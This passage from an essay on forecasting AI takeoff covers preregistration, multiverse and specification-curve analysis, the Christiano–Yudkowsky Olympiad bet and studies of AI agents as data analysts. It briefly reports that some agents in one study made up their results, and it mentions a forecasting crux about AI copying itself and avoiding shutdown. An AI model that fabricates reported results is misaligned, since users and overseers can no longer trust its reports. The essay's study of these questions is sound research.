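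A registered report is a stricter form of preregistration. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, before anyone collects data, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Researchers may add exploratory analyses later but can make only minor changes to the plan, and only with the editor's approval. More than 300 journals now offer this format.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

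*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines 55 large heart trials of drugs and supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered its main outcome before publication, while all 25 later trials had. Of the earlier trials, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 (8%) of the later ones.

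Twelve of the 25 later trials still reported a significant improvement in some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If those researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have reported a success, depending on whether the twelve include the two that succeeded anyway. That is close to the earlier 57%.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the drop. Researchers compared the treatment with a placebo about as often in both periods, so tougher comparisons don't explain it. Unpublished failures probably don't either, since most trials this large get published. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Every trial after 2000 was registered and none before it was, so the data can't separate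 the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around then. Significant benefits are also uncommon in very large trials generally; *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found one on the main outcome in only 33 of 120.

Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. *Preregistration in practice* reports that 44% of the registered reports had positive results, against 96% of the ordinary papers. Two other comparisons, which also counted studies with a plan but no promise of publication, found smaller gaps: 64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%. Some of the difference in the first comparison may therefore come from journals' willingness to publish failures. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

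The registered report format doesn't seem to make research duller. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports against 57 comparable papers. They thought the registered reports were more rigorous and no less novel or creative.

These findings make it likely that committing in advance reduces biased reporting, though none of them isolates its effect. Takeoff forecasters could also use something like the journals' promise. A forecaster who counts jumps in a reference class and dislikes the answer can decide not to write the essay, but a public plan would show that they had started counting.

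### When the results are already known

Preregistration works best when the researcher has not yet seen any results. A takeoff forecaster who registers a reference class today already knows how historical cases such as Hiroshima turned out. No procedure can undo that knowledge, but researchers who work with existing data have three partial remedies.

Disclosure is the simplest way to address a forecaster's prior knowledge of the cases. The Open Science Framework, a large public registry, asks researchers whether their data already exist and how much of the data they have seen. A takeoff forecaster could list every technology whose history they know before writing rules for the reference class, and later report the base rate with and without those cases. This doesn't remove the bias from prior knowledge, but it shows readers where to look for it.

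Researchers can also hold out cases that nobody has examined, develop their rules on other cases, and then apply those rules unchanged to the held-out ones. AI Impacts never fully investigated about fifty of its roughly ninety suggested cases, so these could test whether a rule for drawing trend lines works on new cases. They couldn't supply a base rate, because people had suggested them for looking abrupt. Sempere's list from Wikipedia would be better for estimating a base rate, since nobody has yet studied most of its technologies closely.

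The third remedy is to hide the labels. Some particle physicists have software add a secret number to their result and remove it only after they have settled the analysis. In a study of technologies, an assistant could strip the names and dates from each series, rescale the numbers, mix in some invented series, and ask coders to draw the trend and mark any jumps. Coders would choose between a straight line and a hyperbola without knowing that they were looking at the Great Eastern. They might still recognise a famous curve, so they should guess what each series is, and the researchers should report how often the coders guess correctly.

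In a conversation with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky suggested something similar for bets. He said it would be easier to find disagreements if neither side could look at the graphs and both knew only a couple of early values. He added that they would also need to know little about the field beforehand, which would be hard.

### A protocol for a takeoff study

No one seems to have published a preregistered study of takeoff reference classes. The protocol proposed below combines the practices above with lessons from earlier counts. Its numbers are illustrative.

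| Decision | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Question | When many groups are already trying to improve a technology, how often in a decade does it leap five years ahead in one step? |
| Sense of discontinuity | Price or performance relative to calendar time, not relative to inputs |
| Sampling frame | A dated copy of an encyclopedia's index of technologies, from which a public lottery held after registration selects 60 |
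| Inclusion | Each technology counts from the first year in which ten separate groups were trying to do the same job better, up to 2020 |
| Metric | The price of doing the job once; if there are too few prices to fit a trend, the performance figure that trade publications of the time reported most often |
| Trend | An exponential fitted to the previous 30 years, with at least five data points |
| Threshold | At least five years ahead of the trend and at least twice as good as the previous record |
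| Unit of counting | One technology for one decade |
| Change of mind | The author gives AI a 15% chance of such a jump in the next ten years, and will go below 8% if under 3% of technology-decades contain one, or above 25% if over 8% do |

The question is about five years because a jump that large could defeat DeepMind's plan. The second half of the threshold prevents a slow field from passing with a tiny improvement. Holding the lottery after registration stops the author from trying several random samples and keeping the best.

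The inclusion rule comes from Christiano's theory that jumps are rare in crowded fields, and applying that theory requires a definition of a field. A reader of a discussion between Christiano and Yudkowsky pointed out that few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers began, but many were working on flight if we include balloons and airships. After any surprise, a defender of the theory could define the field narrowly around the winning idea and call that field neglected. Defining a field by the job users want done, before drawing the sample, prevents this.

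Authors should also record where their thresholds came from. Christiano described his test for fast takeoff, based on doublings of world output, as roughly set to break any historical precedent. Another reader replied that AI Impacts had found two precedents for the same pattern of doublings, on longer timescales, around the agricultural revolution. Christiano agreed he had been wrong. He couldn't remember exactly how he chose the number, but thought he had probably been looking at the same data.

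Sixty technologies with an average of five crowded decades each would give 300 technology-decades. We should expect about 6 jumps if the true rate is 2% per decade, and about 30 if it is 10%. If jumps are independent, the author's prediction would move in the right direction about 85% of the time in either case. A reference class of five famous inventions would be much less reliable.

### Nuclear weapons and the printing press

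Nuclear weapons probably won't be drawn in the lottery, in which case they won't affect the base rate, however famous they are. If they are drawn, the first problem is how to define their field. Very few governments have built nuclear weapons, so a field containing only those weapons might never reach ten groups. But if the job is destroying a target with an explosion, the bomb belongs with other explosives, which many chemists were trying to improve.

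The choice of metric causes more trouble. A jump in price means a fall of at least half, and the first nuclear bombs cost more than the TNT they could replace, so there was no jump by that measure. But there are too few earlier prices to fit a trend, so the protocol requires switching to a performance figure. If trade publications mostly reported energy per kilogram, the bomb counts as a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The protocol's rule for missing data can therefore determine whether the most famous case in the debate counts as a jump.

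The author could easily repair the clause by adding that even a thin price record is enough to rule out a jump if the new product costs more than half as much as the old one. This is a sensible change, but anyone who makes it now knows which way it will move the result. The best the author can do is date the amendment, explain it, and report the base rate under both versions.

The difficulty with the printing press is a lack of records. Many workshops copied books by hand before the 1450s, but it is unclear how many were trying to find a better way. Even if ten were, there are too few early book prices to fit a trend. With only one price from before printing and one from fifty years later, we couldn't tell a gradual decline from a sudden drop. The protocol would leave printing unresolved, although Sempere was surely right to treat it as a major break.

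Dropping such cases would bias the count toward well-documented industries, where progress may be smoother. The author could report a range instead, counting the unresolved decades as smooth for the lower end and as jumps for the upper end. If 10 of the 300 technology-decades contained a jump and 45 were unresolved, the range would run from 3% to 18%. The author couldn't tell from so wide a range whether to raise or lower their estimate, but it would accurately reflect how incomplete the records are.

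### Can a plan rescue a weak theory?

In "Is Preregistration Worthwhile?" (2020), Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued that a statistical test provides little evidence about a theory unless the theory clearly implies the prediction being tested. Fixing the analysis in advance doesn't make that implication any clearer, and they saw little reason to expect preregistration to lead researchers to better theories. "Psychology needs to get tired of winning" similarly argues that reforms such as preregistration are necessary but not sufficient, because a field may produce many replicable results without building cumulative knowledge.

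This objection is serious for arguments about takeoff. Someone could register the class of all technologies whose names end in N, follow the plan perfectly, and get an unbiased base rate that is irrelevant to AI. Registering a more respectable class doesn't show that it is relevant either. Bensinger's doubts about bridges would apply equally to a preregistered list of bridges.

Defenders of preregistration can reply that it has a more modest purpose. The psychologist Daniël Lakens has argued that it lets other people judge how severely a researcher tested a claim, that is, how likely the claim was to fail if it was wrong. Readers need this information whether the theory is good or bad. Writing a plan can also reveal where a theory is vague. For example, Christiano's theory doesn't specify what to do when nobody recorded the metric that people cared about most, and this gap is easier to notice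 in a protocol than in an essay. But the reply doesn't answer the objection about relevance. A registered base rate still needs a separate argument that AI belongs in the class.

### The Olympiad forecast

Commitments about future events avoid the problem of known outcomes altogether. The clearest example in the takeoff debate concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians.

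Christiano set out the terms of a bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, after an exchange with Yudkowsky in November 2021. They bet on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad could win a gold medal under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano also gave a probability of less than 4% that an AI would solve the hardest problem. To prevent arguments about which problem that was, he defined it as problem 6, but substituted problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

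*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, solving five of the six problems within the time limit and scoring 35 points out of 42. The contest's own coordinators marked the answers. Willison (2025), in a blog post of the same title, noted that OpenAI's model had earned the same score and also failed only problem 6.

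A public prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he explained that people had earlier been confused about the deadline because he and Yudkowsky had sometimes given it as the end of 2025 instead of the date of the contest. The answer was yes under either deadline.

Christiano's rule about the hardest problem proved useful. In 2024, DeepMind's systems solved problem 6 (algebra) but not problem 3 (combinatorics), so under the rule they had not solved the hardest problem. They also took up to three days. In 2025 the hardest problem was number 6, and both companies' models failed it. So the event Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen. Yudkowsky had offered no rival figure.

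### What one medal says about takeoff

Christiano proposed to score the forecasts in bits, where one bit means that an outcome was twice as likely on one forecast as on the other. The two possible outcomes were worth

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13$$

bits, the first to Yudkowsky if an AI won gold and the second to Christiano if none did. Yudkowsky therefore earned one bit.

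Christiano had also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That is roughly one bit of evidence, which would double the odds and take 30% to 46%. But a reader objected that neither man had spent much time on the question and suggested multiplying the odds by 1.05 instead, which would move 30% only to 31%. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update very much.

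Yudkowsky had good reasons to be cautious. He wrote beforehand that the forecast mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. There was also almost no trend to extrapolate. Another participant thought most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%, and many of them presumably did not expect a hard takeoff. The medal supports their optimism about AI progress as much as it supports Yudkowsky's theory. DeepMind's systems had also reached 28 points in 2024, one short of gold, so the result doesn't look especially abrupt.

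A single forecast like this can't settle much, but many could. If Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed by the same amount on other independent questions, it would take an average of roughly 90 to 105 questions to produce odds of 20 to 1 in favor of whoever was right.

It also helps to say beforehand what an event would mean, as Christiano did. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on the site Metaculus had still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035. The proof surprised them, and people then drew opposite lessons from it. Yudkowsky took it as a warning. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) agreed that powerful AI must be close but thought the order of events was lucky, because AI had become superhuman at research before it could act autonomously in the wider world.

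### Why other bets were hard to find

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a claim that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could also make a surprising prediction, but found no clean disagreement that would be resolved in time. Yudkowsky named several events that would favor Christiano's view, including a $10 trillion training run and ordinary programmers earning millions of dollars a year. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he thought society would face the dangers of AI before anyone spent $10 trillion on a training run. Yudkowsky also complained that he had no way to win, because Christiano's theory didn't require these events to happen soon.

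Economic growth was a more promising subject for a bet. Christiano gave a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. But if Yudkowsky was right, he could collect only when the end of the world looked close, and money would be of little use to him by then.

They came closer with a claim about individual innovations. Christiano said he would be surprised if one clever idea helped more than using four times as much computing power. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, had exceeded that in machine translation when it appeared in 2017, cutting the computing power needed by a factor of about 10 to 100, but he expected gains that large to become rarer as fields grew. His claim is specific enough to test, but the two would first have had to agree on which earlier results were hard to beat.

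Even a good set of bets would take years to judge. Yudkowsky pointed out that if progress is jerky, it will still look smooth in most weeks. Christiano would then win a little credit most of the time, and Yudkowsky would win back more once every year or two. An observer who stopped keeping score after a quiet year would favor Christiano even if Yudkowsky was right.

### An organised attempt to find the disagreement

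The Forecasting Research Institute made a more systematic attempt in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The other two sceptics and everyone in the concerned group were experts in the field. For eight weeks both groups read, argued online and by video, and looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

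The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments. Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. One of the best cruxes was whether an evaluation group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

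The project was about catastrophe rather than the speed of takeoff, but the two groups disagreed partly about timing. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

The groups had also started from different reference classes. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. After eight weeks of discussion, they still had not agreed on a reference class. Most of the questions they chose will be settled in 2030, which will show whose short-term forecasts were better. The institute has left open how much that should affect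 trust in their forecasts for 2100.

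## Reporting every defensible reference class

A preregistered plan commits a forecaster to one reference class, one metric and one way of drawing the trend, so readers don't learn what results other defensible choices would have given. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) raise this problem for psychology in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* and propose multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results.

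No one seems to have published a multiverse analysis of takeoff reference classes, but AI Impacts' data are detailed enough for a small one.

### Seven results out of 120

Steegen and colleagues tried the method on data from Kristina Durante's team. Gelman and Loken had compared that team's work on fertility and voting with Beall and Tracy's. In the team's first study, of 275 women, those at peak fertility were less religious if they were single and more religious if they were in a committed relationship (p = 0.012).

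Durante's team made five choices in preparing the data. For each one, Steegen and colleagues looked for alternatives, taking them where possible from other papers by Durante and her collaborators. They found five ways to divide the cycle into fertile and infertile days, two ways to estimate when the next period would start, three ways to decide who was single, three rules about irregular cycles, and two rules about women who were unsure of their dates. That makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. They dropped 60 as inconsistent because those relied on a woman's own report of her cycle length at one step and on a calculated length at another, which left 120.

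Only 7 of the 120 combinations gave a significant result. In a second study, of 502 women, the effect on religiosity was significant in 88 of 210 combinations, and the effects on social attitudes, voting and donations were significant in about half.

A grid of all the results shows which choices matter. For social attitudes, the result depended mostly on how to classify women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect was nearly always significant if they counted as single and never significant if they counted as being in a relationship. Clearer wording of that answer would have removed the ambiguity and cut the 120 combinations to 40. Steegen and colleagues call this deflating the multiverse. A more precise theory can also deflate it by giving a reason to prefer one option.

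A takeoff multiverse would also contain inconsistent combinations. For example, no ship launched after 1769 could be a hundred years ahead of the hyperbola that AI Impacts fitted to ship sizes. Combining that curve with a hundred-year threshold therefore rules out a later jump, however large the later ships were.

### The hurricane curve

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who ran the false-positive simulations, developed a similar method called specification curve analysis. *Specification Curve* (2015) illustrates it with a study by Kiju Jung and colleagues, which reported that hurricanes with more feminine names killed more people, supposedly because people found them less threatening and took fewer precautions. Critics published four letters in reply, each proposing an analysis in which the effect went away.

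The first step is to list the reasonable specifications, meaning those that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate one another. The logarithms of x + 1 and x + 1.1, for instance, are practically the same choice, so only one belongs on the list. Simonsohn and colleagues identified five main decisions in the hurricane study. One was which storms to leave out. Jung's team had dropped the two deadliest, Katrina and Audrey, but an analyst could also keep both, drop only Katrina, or drop some of the most destructive storms as well. Another was whether to rate each name's femininity on a scale or classify it as male or female. Combining the options for all five decisions gave 1,728 specifications.

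Simonsohn and colleagues also left out some sensible options. In the supplement to the published version, *Specification curve analysis* (2020), they say they could reasonably have added tropical storms, or hurricanes from other parts of the world. They decided against it because most researchers can't expand their data so easily.

The second step is to run the specifications and plot the results from smallest to largest, with marks underneath showing the choices behind each one. The estimates ranged from about one fewer death to 12 more deaths for a feminine name. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 were in the direction that Jung's team predicted, but only 37 (2%) were statistically significant. *Which Data to Meta-Analyze, and How?* (2022) points out that multiverse analysis has the same two steps.

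The third step tests the whole curve jointly. Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any connection between names and deaths but leaves the rest of the data unchanged. They did this 500 times, running all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled data set. The real data had 37 significant specifications, and 425 of the 500 shuffled data sets had at least that many, so the real data contained no more significant results than chance would produce (p = 0.85).

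The test also shows why agreement among specifications can mislead. Nearly 99% of the hurricane estimates had the same sign, but a result this one-sided was not unusual in the shuffled data (p = 0.16). The specifications all use much the same data, so they tend to agree even when there is no effect.

Some findings do hold up under this method. Simonsohn and colleagues applied it to an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers. Applicants with distinctively Black names received fewer callbacks in all 90 specifications, and the difference was significant in 85. The joint test gave p < 0.002.

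### Eight base rates from one table

The AI Impacts investigation sorted its 38 trends by type of metric. A product metric describes goods or services that people can use, and a technical metric describes a basic physical quantity, such as the brightness of a lamp. A performance measure comes close to the purpose of the work, while a feature is only one desirable quality. The size of a ship is a product feature, and the amount of cotton one person can gin in a day is a measure of product performance. The remaining eight trends include some about whole industries or societies and some meant to capture overall value, such as the price of books.

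Four types of metric and two thresholds for a jump give eight specifications. The table lists them as a specification curve, from the lowest base rate to the highest.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trends with a jump | 0% | 13% | 13% | 33% | 38% | 50% | 69% | 81% |
| Number of trends | 0 of 6 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
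| 95% interval | 0–46% | 0–53% | 0–53% | 4–78% | 9–76% | 16–84% | 41–89% | 54–96% |
| *Type of metric* | | | | | | | | |
| Product feature | | | | | | | ● | ● |
| Technical feature | | | | | ● | ● | | |
| Product performance | ● | | | ● | | | | |
| All other types | | ● | ● | | | | | |
| *Size of jump* | | | | | | | | |
| Ten years or more | | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● |
| A hundred years or more | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● | |

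A forecaster could therefore take a base rate of 0% or 81% from the same data set. Specifications 2 and 3 give the same result because all the jumps in the last group came from a single trend. That trend had five jumps, four of them worth more than a century of progress, which matches AI Impacts' description of total book production.

The type of metric affects the base rate much more than the threshold does. At either threshold, the shares for the highest and lowest types differ by 69 percentage points. Raising the threshold from ten years to a hundred lowers the share by 33 points for product performance and by 13 or less for the other types. The type of metric accounts for about 88% of the variance among the eight base rates. Other choices also matter less than the type of metric. For instance, counting only robust jumps lowers the share across all 38 trends by about 11 points.

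### Features and purposes

The 24 trends that measure features account for 81 of the 88 jumps, and the other 14 account for 7. This fits AI Impacts' suggestion that progress is smoother on the measures people care about most. The pattern makes sense because engineers can often improve one feature suddenly by sacrificing others. A shipbuilder with enough money can build a ship several times larger than any before it, but the ship may be hard to fill with passengers or bring into port. Carrying passengers more cheaply usually requires many improvements at once.

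But the evidence for this pattern is thin, because only six trends measure product performance. Of the 30 trends that measure features or product performance, 14 had a jump equal to more than a century of progress, and all 14 measure features. If we shuffled the two labels at random among the 30 trends, all 14 would be labeled as features only 1.3% of the time.

This figure depends on two judgements that could reasonably have gone the other way. For cotton ginning, one of the six performance trends, AI Impacts found that two early machines, from 1747 and 1788, each looked like a jump of more than a thousand years, but suspected that it didn't know about the machines that came before them. It evidently left both out, since it lists no large jumps for product performance. If we include them, one of the six trends has a large jump, and random labels would produce a gap at least that wide 8%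 of the time.

The other judgement concerns the speed of sending a message across the Atlantic. This trend had three jumps of more than a thousand years, so AI Impacts must have classified it as a feature, but speed was arguably the whole purpose of a transatlantic telegraph. If we move message speed to the performance group as well, two of seven performance trends have a large jump. The base rate, which began at 0%, is now 29%, and random labels would produce a gap between the groups at least this wide about 19% of the time.

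The length of the records may also explain part of the pattern, because a longer record has more chances to contain a jump. AI Impacts traces building height, a feature, back more than 4,000 years, while its ratings of chess programs cover only 34.

It is also unclear which type of metric suits AI. Scores on most AI tests are features, because nobody builds a model just to pass a particular test. The economic value of all the work AI can do would be closer to a measure of purpose. The performance trends are the better guide to whether AI will transform the economy suddenly. But a single ability, such as breaking into computer systems, could be dangerous even if the overall value of AI were rising smoothly, and the higher rates for features would be more relevant to that risk.

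### Why there is no joint test for takeoff

Simonsohn and colleagues could shuffle the hurricanes' names because any hurricane could have received any name. A base rate is the share of cases in which something happened, so it has no treatment to shuffle. The labels for type of metric can be shuffled, as above, but this only tests whether the types differ, not whether jumps are common, and nobody assigned the labels at random.

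Arguments about takeoff also lack an agreed null hypothesis. For the hurricanes, the null hypothesis was that names have no effect on deaths. Both sides of the takeoff debate accept that some technologies have jumped, which rules out the obvious counterpart, that technologies never jump. One forecaster might test the data against a base rate of 5% and another against 30%, and there is no neutral reason to prefer either.

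The cases overlap too, since one event can cause a jump in several trends. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, counts as a jump in all three trends for the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The intervals in the table are too narrow because they are calculated as if every trend were independent.

When a study has no random assignment, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the existing cases, with repeats allowed, to see how much the results vary. A takeoff analyst could draw whole areas of technology instead of single trends, which would deal with most of the overlap. But bootstrapping wouldn't correct for the way AI Impacts chose its cases.

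*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists several related methods that don't require a null hypothesis. One is the vibration ratio, which is the largest estimate divided by the smallest. It doesn't work here because the smallest base rate is zero, but the gap of 81 percentage points between the largest and smallest rates conveys the same information. Another is extreme bounds analysis, which in its strictest form accepts a conclusion only if every specification supports it. Very few conclusions about jumps would pass. All eight specifications support the undisputed claim that fewer than nine in ten trends jump.

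It is more informative to state a claim in advance and count how many specifications support it. For example, two of the eight specifications, both about product features, support the claim that most trends contain a jump. Three support the claim that fewer than one in five do. An analyst could also leave out one area of technology at a time. Without the height of buildings and other structures, which supplies four trends, the share for product features falls from 81% to 75%, so the finding that most of them contain a jump doesn't depend on tall buildings.

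Simulation is the closest substitute for shuffling. An analyst could generate artificial records of technologies that improve smoothly, add realistic noise and gaps, and then apply the same rules for drawing trends and marking jumps. Any jumps the rules found would be false alarms. If they found jumps in 30% of the smooth records, a base rate of 33% in the real ones would be little evidence of real jumps. The analyst could then add jumps of known size and see how many the rules detect. The results would depend on what counts as realistic noise, but others could check and change that assumption.

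### When the options are not equivalent

The main objection to these methods is that the specifications may not be equally good. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, point out that with only a few poor options, bad specifications can quickly outnumber good ones. Suppose an analysis involves five choices with three options each, and one option is clearly best for each choice. Only one of the 243 specifications, or 0.4%, is the right one. The median of the 243 could be far from the truth, and the analysis would look more trustworthy because of its size.

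They demonstrate this with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation has a direct effect of 0.20 on depression, measured on a standard scale. They first combined every option they could think of, without asking which were sensible. The 19 ways to measure inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for extreme values made 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, so anyone who relied on it would have concluded that inflammation has almost no effect.

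Much of the error came from controlling for fatigue, which both inflammation and depression cause in the simulated data. Controlling for a shared effect of two variables distorts the estimated relationship between them, and most of the specifications that included fatigue gave negative estimates. Del Giudice and Gangestad then reconsidered each choice on its merits, which eliminated about 99% of the specifications and left two sets of six. One set assumed that depression causes fatigue, which was true in the simulation, and its estimates ranged from 0.14 to 0.16. They fell short of 0.20 because the measures of inflammation were imperfect. The other set assumed that fatigue contributes to depression, and its estimates were close to zero.

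A researcher with real data couldn't tell from the data which set was right. But the two sets would show her what to investigate next, whereas a median of 0.01 would suggest there was nothing to find.

Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend asking of every choice whether its options are practically equivalent, whether one is better, or whether nobody knows. Only equivalent options belong together in one multiverse. If one option is better, the researcher should use it, and if nobody knows, she should analyse the options separately. Options that answer different questions also need separate analyses. The choices in a count of past jumps might be sorted like this:

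| Choice | How the options compare | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tallest structure or tallest freestanding structure | Almost equivalent | Count them as one case |
| Straight line or exponential, for a record that has doubled at regular intervals | The exponential is better | Drop the straight line |
| Exponential or hyperbola, for ship size | Nobody knows | Report a separate curve for each |
| Jumps of ten years or of a hundred | They answer different questions | Report a separate curve for each |
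| Features or performance | They answer different questions | Report a separate curve for each |

By this standard, the curve of eight base rates should not be reduced to a single number. Their average, 37%, mixes the chance that some feature of a technology will leap ahead with the chance that its usefulness will. The curve is still useful for finding which choice matters most.

That choice is also close to what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about. Christiano expects steady progress on whatever many people are trying to improve, which is a reason to look at performance. Yudkowsky expects trouble from abilities that nobody was tracking, and features are probably the better guide to those. Simonsohn and colleagues say that researchers who disagree this deeply about which analyses are valid need better theory, and that more data analysis won't help. A specification curve can distinguish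 such disagreements from superficial ones. If Christiano and Yudkowsky each drew a curve from the specifications they considered valid, and the curves barely overlapped, they would know that their disagreement wasn't about the threshold or the shape of the trend line.

### Choosing the multiverse

Choosing which specifications to list is another forking path. The median of the eight base rates is 35%. An analyst who leaves out the group of other metrics because it is miscellaneous gets a median of 44%. A second analyst who leaves out product features because the height of a pyramid has little to do with AI gets 23%. Both exclusions are reasonable, and either analyst could describe the result as a summary of every defensible specification.

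Simonsohn and colleagues accept that experts will draw up different lists and that no list is complete. They argue that it is harder to manipulate a whole family of analyses unnoticed than a single one. That argument is fair for 1,728 specifications but less reassuring for eight.

Linde and colleagues recommend focusing on the most important choices and preregistering them, because deciding which choices are important gives the researcher another degree of freedom. They also recommend reporting the combinations that fail to produce a result. In a count of jumps, these would include unresolved cases such as the printing press.

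### Asking many analysts

Letting many people analyse the data independently also reduces one person's influence over the list. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) recruited 29 teams (61 analysts in total) to find out whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. All the teams had the same records of 2,053 players and the 3,147 referees they had encountered.

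The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for dark-skinned players. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different sets of control variables. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, and other analysts' ratings of the quality of their work each explained little of the variation.

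Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), who reanalysed the study's data in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, say the study became a standard reference in debates about the credibility of the social sciences. A larger project, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), found more moderate results. For each of 100 published studies, at least five researchers independently reanalysed one claim. 34% of the reanalyses came very close to the original estimate, but 74% reached the same conclusion. Most of the others found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite.

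If takeoff researchers tried this, the teams would need to be free to choose the cases as well as the analysis. The referee study gave every team the same players, which would be like giving every team AI Impacts' 38 trends. The teams might then agree closely about those trends even if other technologies would have led to a different answer.

### AI agents as analysts

Projects like these take months or years to organise, but AI agents can now do much of the work. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran agents 4,946 times on three data sets, including the one about referees. Each agent received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then cleaned the data, chose a method and wrote a report. Another AI model checked the agents' work and passed 67% of the runs. In some of the failed runs, the agent had made up its results.

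Even among the runs that passed, agents with the same data and hypothesis often reached opposite conclusions. Bertran and colleagues could also steer the agents by either describing the hypothesis as implausible or encouraging them to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these instructions, depending on the data set. Changing only whether the hypothesis was described as plausible or implausible made a comparatively modest difference.

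In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents the same records of stock trades and six hypotheses about how the market had changed. On most of the hypotheses, a few choices explained much of the disagreement. For example, whether an agent counted dollars or shares explained 95% of the variance in estimates of the growth in trading volume. As with features and performance, the agents were measuring different things.

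The agents also considered a narrower range of methods than human researchers had. Written reviews from other agents hardly changed the spread of estimates. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, the spread shrank sharply, but mostly because they copied what they had read. AI analysts may therefore agree only because they share habits or have seen the same examples.

Gao and Xiao then tried a more controlled approach on ten published papers. One agent listed the possible choices, and another rejected the invalid ones before any agent had calculated a result. A third ran the remaining specifications, and a fourth checked the work. The process produced 1,755 estimates and cost tens of dollars per paper. Depending on the paper, 22% to 100% of the valid specifications agreed with the direction of the published result. Far fewer were also statistically significant, and in two papers none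 were. Five of the ten papers contained claims of robustness that their own data did not support.

This division of labour would suit a study of takeoff reference classes. One agent could list technologies and metrics without looking up their histories, and another could discard poor metrics before anyone collected the data. A third could draw the trends with the names and dates removed. At this price, a research group could afford to analyse thousands of specifications instead of eight.

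But AI agents, like human forecasters, have information about how the famous cases turned out. A language model's training data includes text about Hiroshima and the Wright brothers, and probably about AI Impacts and the arguments between Christiano and Yudkowsky. An agent that lists nuclear weapons as a comparison for AI may be repeating what people have written about takeoff. Running it a thousand times would not produce a thousand independent opinions.

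AI agents also make selective reporting easier, because they can run many analyses with little effort. Someone who expects a fast takeoff could tell a hundred agents to look for reference classes full of jumps and publish the most convincing one, with its own specification curve. Bertran and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes an analysis by AI agents disclose the instructions and report the full range of results. For a takeoff study, that would have to include the runs in which the agents chose a different reference class.

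## Rules for choosing or weighting reference classes

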